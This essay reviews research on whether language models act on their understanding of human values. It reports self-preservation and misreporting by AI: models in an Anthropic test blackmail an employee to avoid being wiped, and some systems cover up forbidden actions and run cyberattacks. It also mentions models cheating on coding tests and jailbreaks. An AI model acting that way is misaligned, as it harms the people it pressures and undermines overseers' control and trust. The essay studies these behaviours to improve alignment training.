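A model that answered all these questions correctly might still not act on the answers. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) started a long dispute about how much comfort to take from what language models understand. He addressed Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had warned for years that powerful AI would be very hard to align with human values.

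In one of Yudkowsky's parables, you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie that takes the wish literally might throw her out of it. The wish leaves out that she should be alive and unhurt, along with countless other things you care about. Barnett took such stories to mean that MIRI expected it to be very hard to specify human values, that is, to produce an explicit function that people could consult to find out how good an outcome is. He quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett argued that GPT-4 was already close to judging outcomes about as well as an average person, since you could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible verdict. He concluded that specifying values, one of two hard problems, had turned out to be easier than MIRI had thought. He didn't claim that GPT-4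 cared about good outcomes, and he agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had not believed since 1996 that a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He had used the hidden complexity of wishes to argue instead that nobody has a reliable method for getting any particular aim into an AI's preferences, and that more can go wrong when the aim is more complicated. Soares likewise recalled that people had expected an AI to learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching humans, and had thought the hard part was making it care about them. Bensinger said that skill with language would justify much more optimism only if somebody could explain how to use it to solve a major part of the alignment problem.

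The comments on Barnett's essay contain a useful test of his idea. A supporter could write a very short program that asks GPT what is good and then does it. A critic answered that an equally short program could phone a random stranger and ask the same question, which nobody would call progress on alignment. Others objected that the stranger would be slow, lack context and be less intelligent than the system asking for advice, whereas a language model could be built into that system and have access to all of the system's information.

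That is a fair reply to the joke about the stranger, but it doesn't show how to make the verdicts govern the system's actions, which is what Yudkowsky doubted. Barnett has a point about the history, since he quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceding that neither of them expected AI to become so good with language so early. But his evidence mostly concerns ordinary cases, such as whether a rescue should leave your mother unhurt. Agreeing with an average person about those is much easier than working out what Ben, let alone humanity, would want with better information. Barnett considers that too high a standard, and points out that Yudkowsky has said he would settle for an AI that doesn't kill everyone.

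In an experiment at Anthropic, some models clearly understood the ethical problem with an action but took it anyway. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a fictional scenario in which a model with the goal of serving American interests reads a company's emails. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models that chose to blackmail him often first wrote that this could count as blackmail and was ethically doubtful, then decided that the goal was more important.

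These models apparently understood the ethics well enough. They also needed some counterfactual judgment, since the plan makes sense only if Kyle would cancel the wipe when threatened and wouldn't otherwise. Such judgment can be used to harm people as well as to help them. The blackmailing models used what they knew, whereas the models that Gu and colleagues tested in *SimpleToM* recognised that Mary was unaware of the mould but didn't use that fact when predicting what she would do.

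### Training on documents about AIs

If models learn expectations about people from text, they may also learn expectations about AIs, including themselves. Much writing about AI concerns machines that deceive or attack their makers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing makes models behave worse in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and varied only the material about AI. One model received ordinary text. Another received the same text without the roughly 9 per cent of documents flagged by a list of blocked terms. Two more received the ordinary text plus roughly 1 per cent of invented documents, in which AIs facing high-stakes choices behaved either well or badly.

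The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first column of results below, with about 2,800 per question for each kind of behaviour. They didn't cover the situations in the second column, which came from textbooks.

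| Training text | Bad choices, covered situations (%) | Bad choices, other situations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI material removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones, and also affected answers to the textbook questions. Random guessing would produce bad choices 50 per cent of the time, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight tendency to choose well, and the bad examples did little more than remove it. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training,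 which is hard to explain if models simply imitate the AIs described in their training text.

OpenAI researchers got similarly surprising results when they tried the method on a more capable model. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of a model the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. The researchers then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On questions like Tice and colleagues', the versions ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. On most of the more realistic conversation tests, the versions trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the version with no extra documents. On tests of the models as agents,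 such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the average scores didn't differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made misbehaviour more salient to the model, helping it learn good behaviour more efficiently during later training. The team used about 340 million tokens of these documents and added them only after pretraining, while Tice and colleagues used over 5 billion, most of them during pretraining. Using more documents, or adding them earlier, might have had more effect on the realistic tests.

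### Examples, reasons and stories

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's blackmail came from the same source. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations. When the model had to act as an agent in a dramatic situation, it may therefore have treated the prompt as the start of a story and continued it as science fiction would. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

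The researchers first tried to correct the behaviour directly, by generating thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests and training the model on answers in which the AI did nothing wrong. They then tried answers that also discussed the ethics of the situation. In a third set of training data, only the users faced dilemmas, and the AI gave thoughtful replies when they asked for advice. The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

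| Extra training | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 15 |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 3 |
| Advice to users | about 1 |
| Advice to users, without a final revision of the replies | 19 |

In the second and third rows the AI always behaved well, so the reasoning must account for most of the difference. Training on 3 million tokens of the advice achieved the same rate as training on about 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader audit of misconduct. Nearly all of the benefit depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) generally favours good judgment over strict rules, and describes good values as real care for others combined with the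 practical wisdom to apply it.

The researchers also had a model write fiction about AIs that act in accordance with the constitution, then trained Claude on the stories as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Many of the stories described everyday difficult conversations, and the narration explained what the AI was thinking and how it kept calm or set boundaries. The stories weren't about blackmail or anything like it. Training on such stories together with documents about the constitution reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Adding about 12,000 of the stories that emphasised good "mental health" to the researchers' other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail was necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

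### Teaching values from the start

*From Model Training to Model Raising*, a 2025 proposal by Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, goes further and recommends rewriting all of a model's pretraining text as the experiences of a single narrator. The narrator might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather, or read a biography of a scientist who falsified data and notice how one lie required more lies and ruined the scientist's reputation. Aydin and colleagues hope that values learned alongside knowledge would be harder to remove than values added later.

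In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted a short comment into about 10 per cent of the documents in a pretraining collection. They chose all the documents that a classifier had rated as harmful and an equal quantity of harmless text. Each comment gave the first-person reaction of an assistant with a particular set of written values. The researchers then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The same comments appeared throughout pretraining for some models, only near the end for others, and not at all for the rest. All the models received the same post-training, in which the assistant spoke in the voice of the comments.

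The models were then tested on moral dilemmas that their training hadn't covered. In one, an AI discovers that trial results for a life-saving drug are fabricated. It can report the fraud or hide it so that patients keep the drug. Models trained on the comments from the start made fewer risky choices, such as hiding the fraud, and prioritized truthfulness and justice most. Models trained on them only late did no better than models never trained on them, and prioritized learning and creativity. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model with less training to 19 points in the larger one. Training on the comments late was enough to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

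The researchers measured choices by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two written options, so the results concern stated preferences more than conduct. The models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the comparison of early and late training is unusually well controlled because both groups learned from the same comments.

Values taught through documents don't always last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 invented reports in which institutions that considered animal welfare got better results. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassion towards animals, while a version trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40 per cent. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions. The comparison also favoured the reports, because the model learned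 from about 27 times as many report tokens as answer tokens.

### Bleak stories in a prompt

A story in the prompt can also affect a model without any training. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, gave models long narratives of bullying, betrayal, corruption and abandonment before asking them questions about right and wrong. Average accuracy fell by 12 to 31 per cent, with the largest drops on ambiguous cases and those involving vulnerable people. First-person narratives had a stronger effect than third-person ones.

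The errors followed the content of the stories, which suggests that the models were not just distracted by a long and upsetting prompt. Narratives about bullying and abandonment made the models' answers more fatalistic and less sympathetic, while those about corruption made them more cynical about institutions. In one example, a student says that classmates mock him and asks what to do. A model would normally suggest talking to a teacher or parent. After the bleak narratives, it told him that most people only watch and that it might be safer to stop expecting help.

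This answer may show a change of belief more than a change of values. The model could give the student's welfare as much weight as before but now predict that a teacher wouldn't help if he asked, because nobody in the stories ever helps. If so, the stories changed the advice by changing the model's judgment about what would happen if he asked. Alternatively, the model may just have matched the tone of the preceding text. A tester could distinguish these explanations by asking the model how likely a teacher would be to help, and by telling it in some versions that this teacher always helps.

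### How far such training carries

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, is much less encouraging than *Teaching Claude Why*, from May. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and computers, and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

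The two statements are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had already found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. They also warned that their audits covered a limited set of failures. Their better methods carried over further than the ones they replaced, but that doesn't show they carried over far enough. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports a more optimistic result. AI agents devised post-training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on a new benchmark, in longer conversations and on larger models. But in each case the agents knew which problem they were trying to fix, whereas Lindsey is concerned with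 behaviour in situations that nobody prepared for.

Training a model in values can also damage the judgment it needs to give good advice. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions where reasonable people differ. One such decision might be whether to accept a promotion that means moving away from ageing parents. For each of six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism, one copy of a model learned to prefer one side and another copy the other.

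The models soon chose the trained side almost every time, as intended. With more training, they also became worse at answering from the opposite point of view when the prompt told them to. Dierking and colleagues wanted to know whether the models could no longer recognize which answer fitted that point of view, or could recognize it but didn't give it, so they asked separately which answer matched a description of the value. When a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually failed this question too. Further training on the recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability without greatly changing the models' default choices.

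The training was deliberately one-sided, and the researchers don't present it as typical of how companies train their products. But it shows one way informed preference could go wrong. If a model that has learned to value independence can't identify which choice suits someone devoted to her family, it can't predict what she would want if she knew more.

### Whether counterfactual judgment changed the behaviour

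Documents and stories can change what models choose, at least in tests. The experiments don't establish that the models learned what follows from good and bad actions and then acted on that knowledge, because the models could have learned several things from the same documents. Tice and colleagues' documents, for example, described both what an AI did and why it avoided the alternative. Their model could have learned the reasons, or just that AIs usually behave well.

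Some details count against counterfactual judgment as the explanation. OpenAI found that examples of good and bad behaviour had similar effects on most realistic tests, and suggested that the topic of the documents mattered more than the events in them. In Anthropic's experiment, the instruction that produced the best ethical reasoning was to be transparent, oppose deception, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans. It did not mention working out how other people would be affected. After the advice training, the model went through its options in Kyle's case and mentioned that exposure could destroy his marriage, but it rejected blackmail mainly because it was manipulative and would betray the model's principles.

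The comments in Minder and colleagues' experiment are also unlikely to teach a model about consequences, because the model that wrote them saw only the text before each comment. It could judge what had happened so far but could not see how things turned out. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately made compassion and success appear together across many subjects. A model could learn from this that the two go together (level 1 on Pearl's ladder) without learning when compassion causes success (level 2).

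A better experiment would vary the consequences and the examples separately. Researchers could write several thousand stories about AI assistants in invented workplaces and train copies of the same model on different versions of them.

| Version | What the assistant does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Example only | Always behaves well | The story stops before any result |
| True consequences | Behaves well in half the stories and badly in half | Whatever the action would plausibly cause |
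| Shuffled consequences | The same as with true consequences | The same kinds of results, assigned to actions at random |
| Principles only | Nothing, since these are essays about good conduct | No results |

The versions with true and shuffled consequences would contain the same actions and outcomes in the same proportions, with no comment on who was right. They would differ only in which outcome follows which action. Suppose misconduct falls from 40 per cent to 25 after training on true consequences and to 26 after training on shuffled ones. Learning what the actions cause would then explain almost none of the improvement. If misconduct instead stays at 40 per cent after training on shuffled consequences, learning what the actions cause probably explains the improvement.

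Even then, the model might have learned only that lies tend to precede disasters. Some of the stories with true consequences should therefore include disasters that would have happened anyway, and the tests should include pairs of new cases in which the usual pattern gives the wrong answer. These cases should concern decisions that no rule about honesty or obedience settles. For example, an assistant that handles Ben's post could deliver Anna's letter tonight or tomorrow. In one case, Ben has an important interview in the morning and would lie awake if he read the letter tonight. In the other, he has the same interview, but Anna is emigrating at dawn, so he would miss his chance to see her if the letter came tomorrow. A model that uses counterfactual judgment should wait in the first case and deliver the letter tonight in the second.

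The researchers would let some copies of the model act and ask other copies what would happen under each choice. Like the recognition questions in Dierking and colleagues' study, this would show whether a model chose badly because it misjudged the consequences or despite judging them correctly. The researchers could also train another copy only on counterfactual questions about people, with no AIs and no moral content, to find out whether better judgment alone changes conduct.

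The effect may depend on the model's existing goals. A model whose goal is to help Ben would use better judgment to time the letter well, while one whose goal is to avoid being wiped would use it to predict whether Kyle would give in. The experiment should therefore start from models with different goals, since the same training could reduce misconduct in one and increase it in another.
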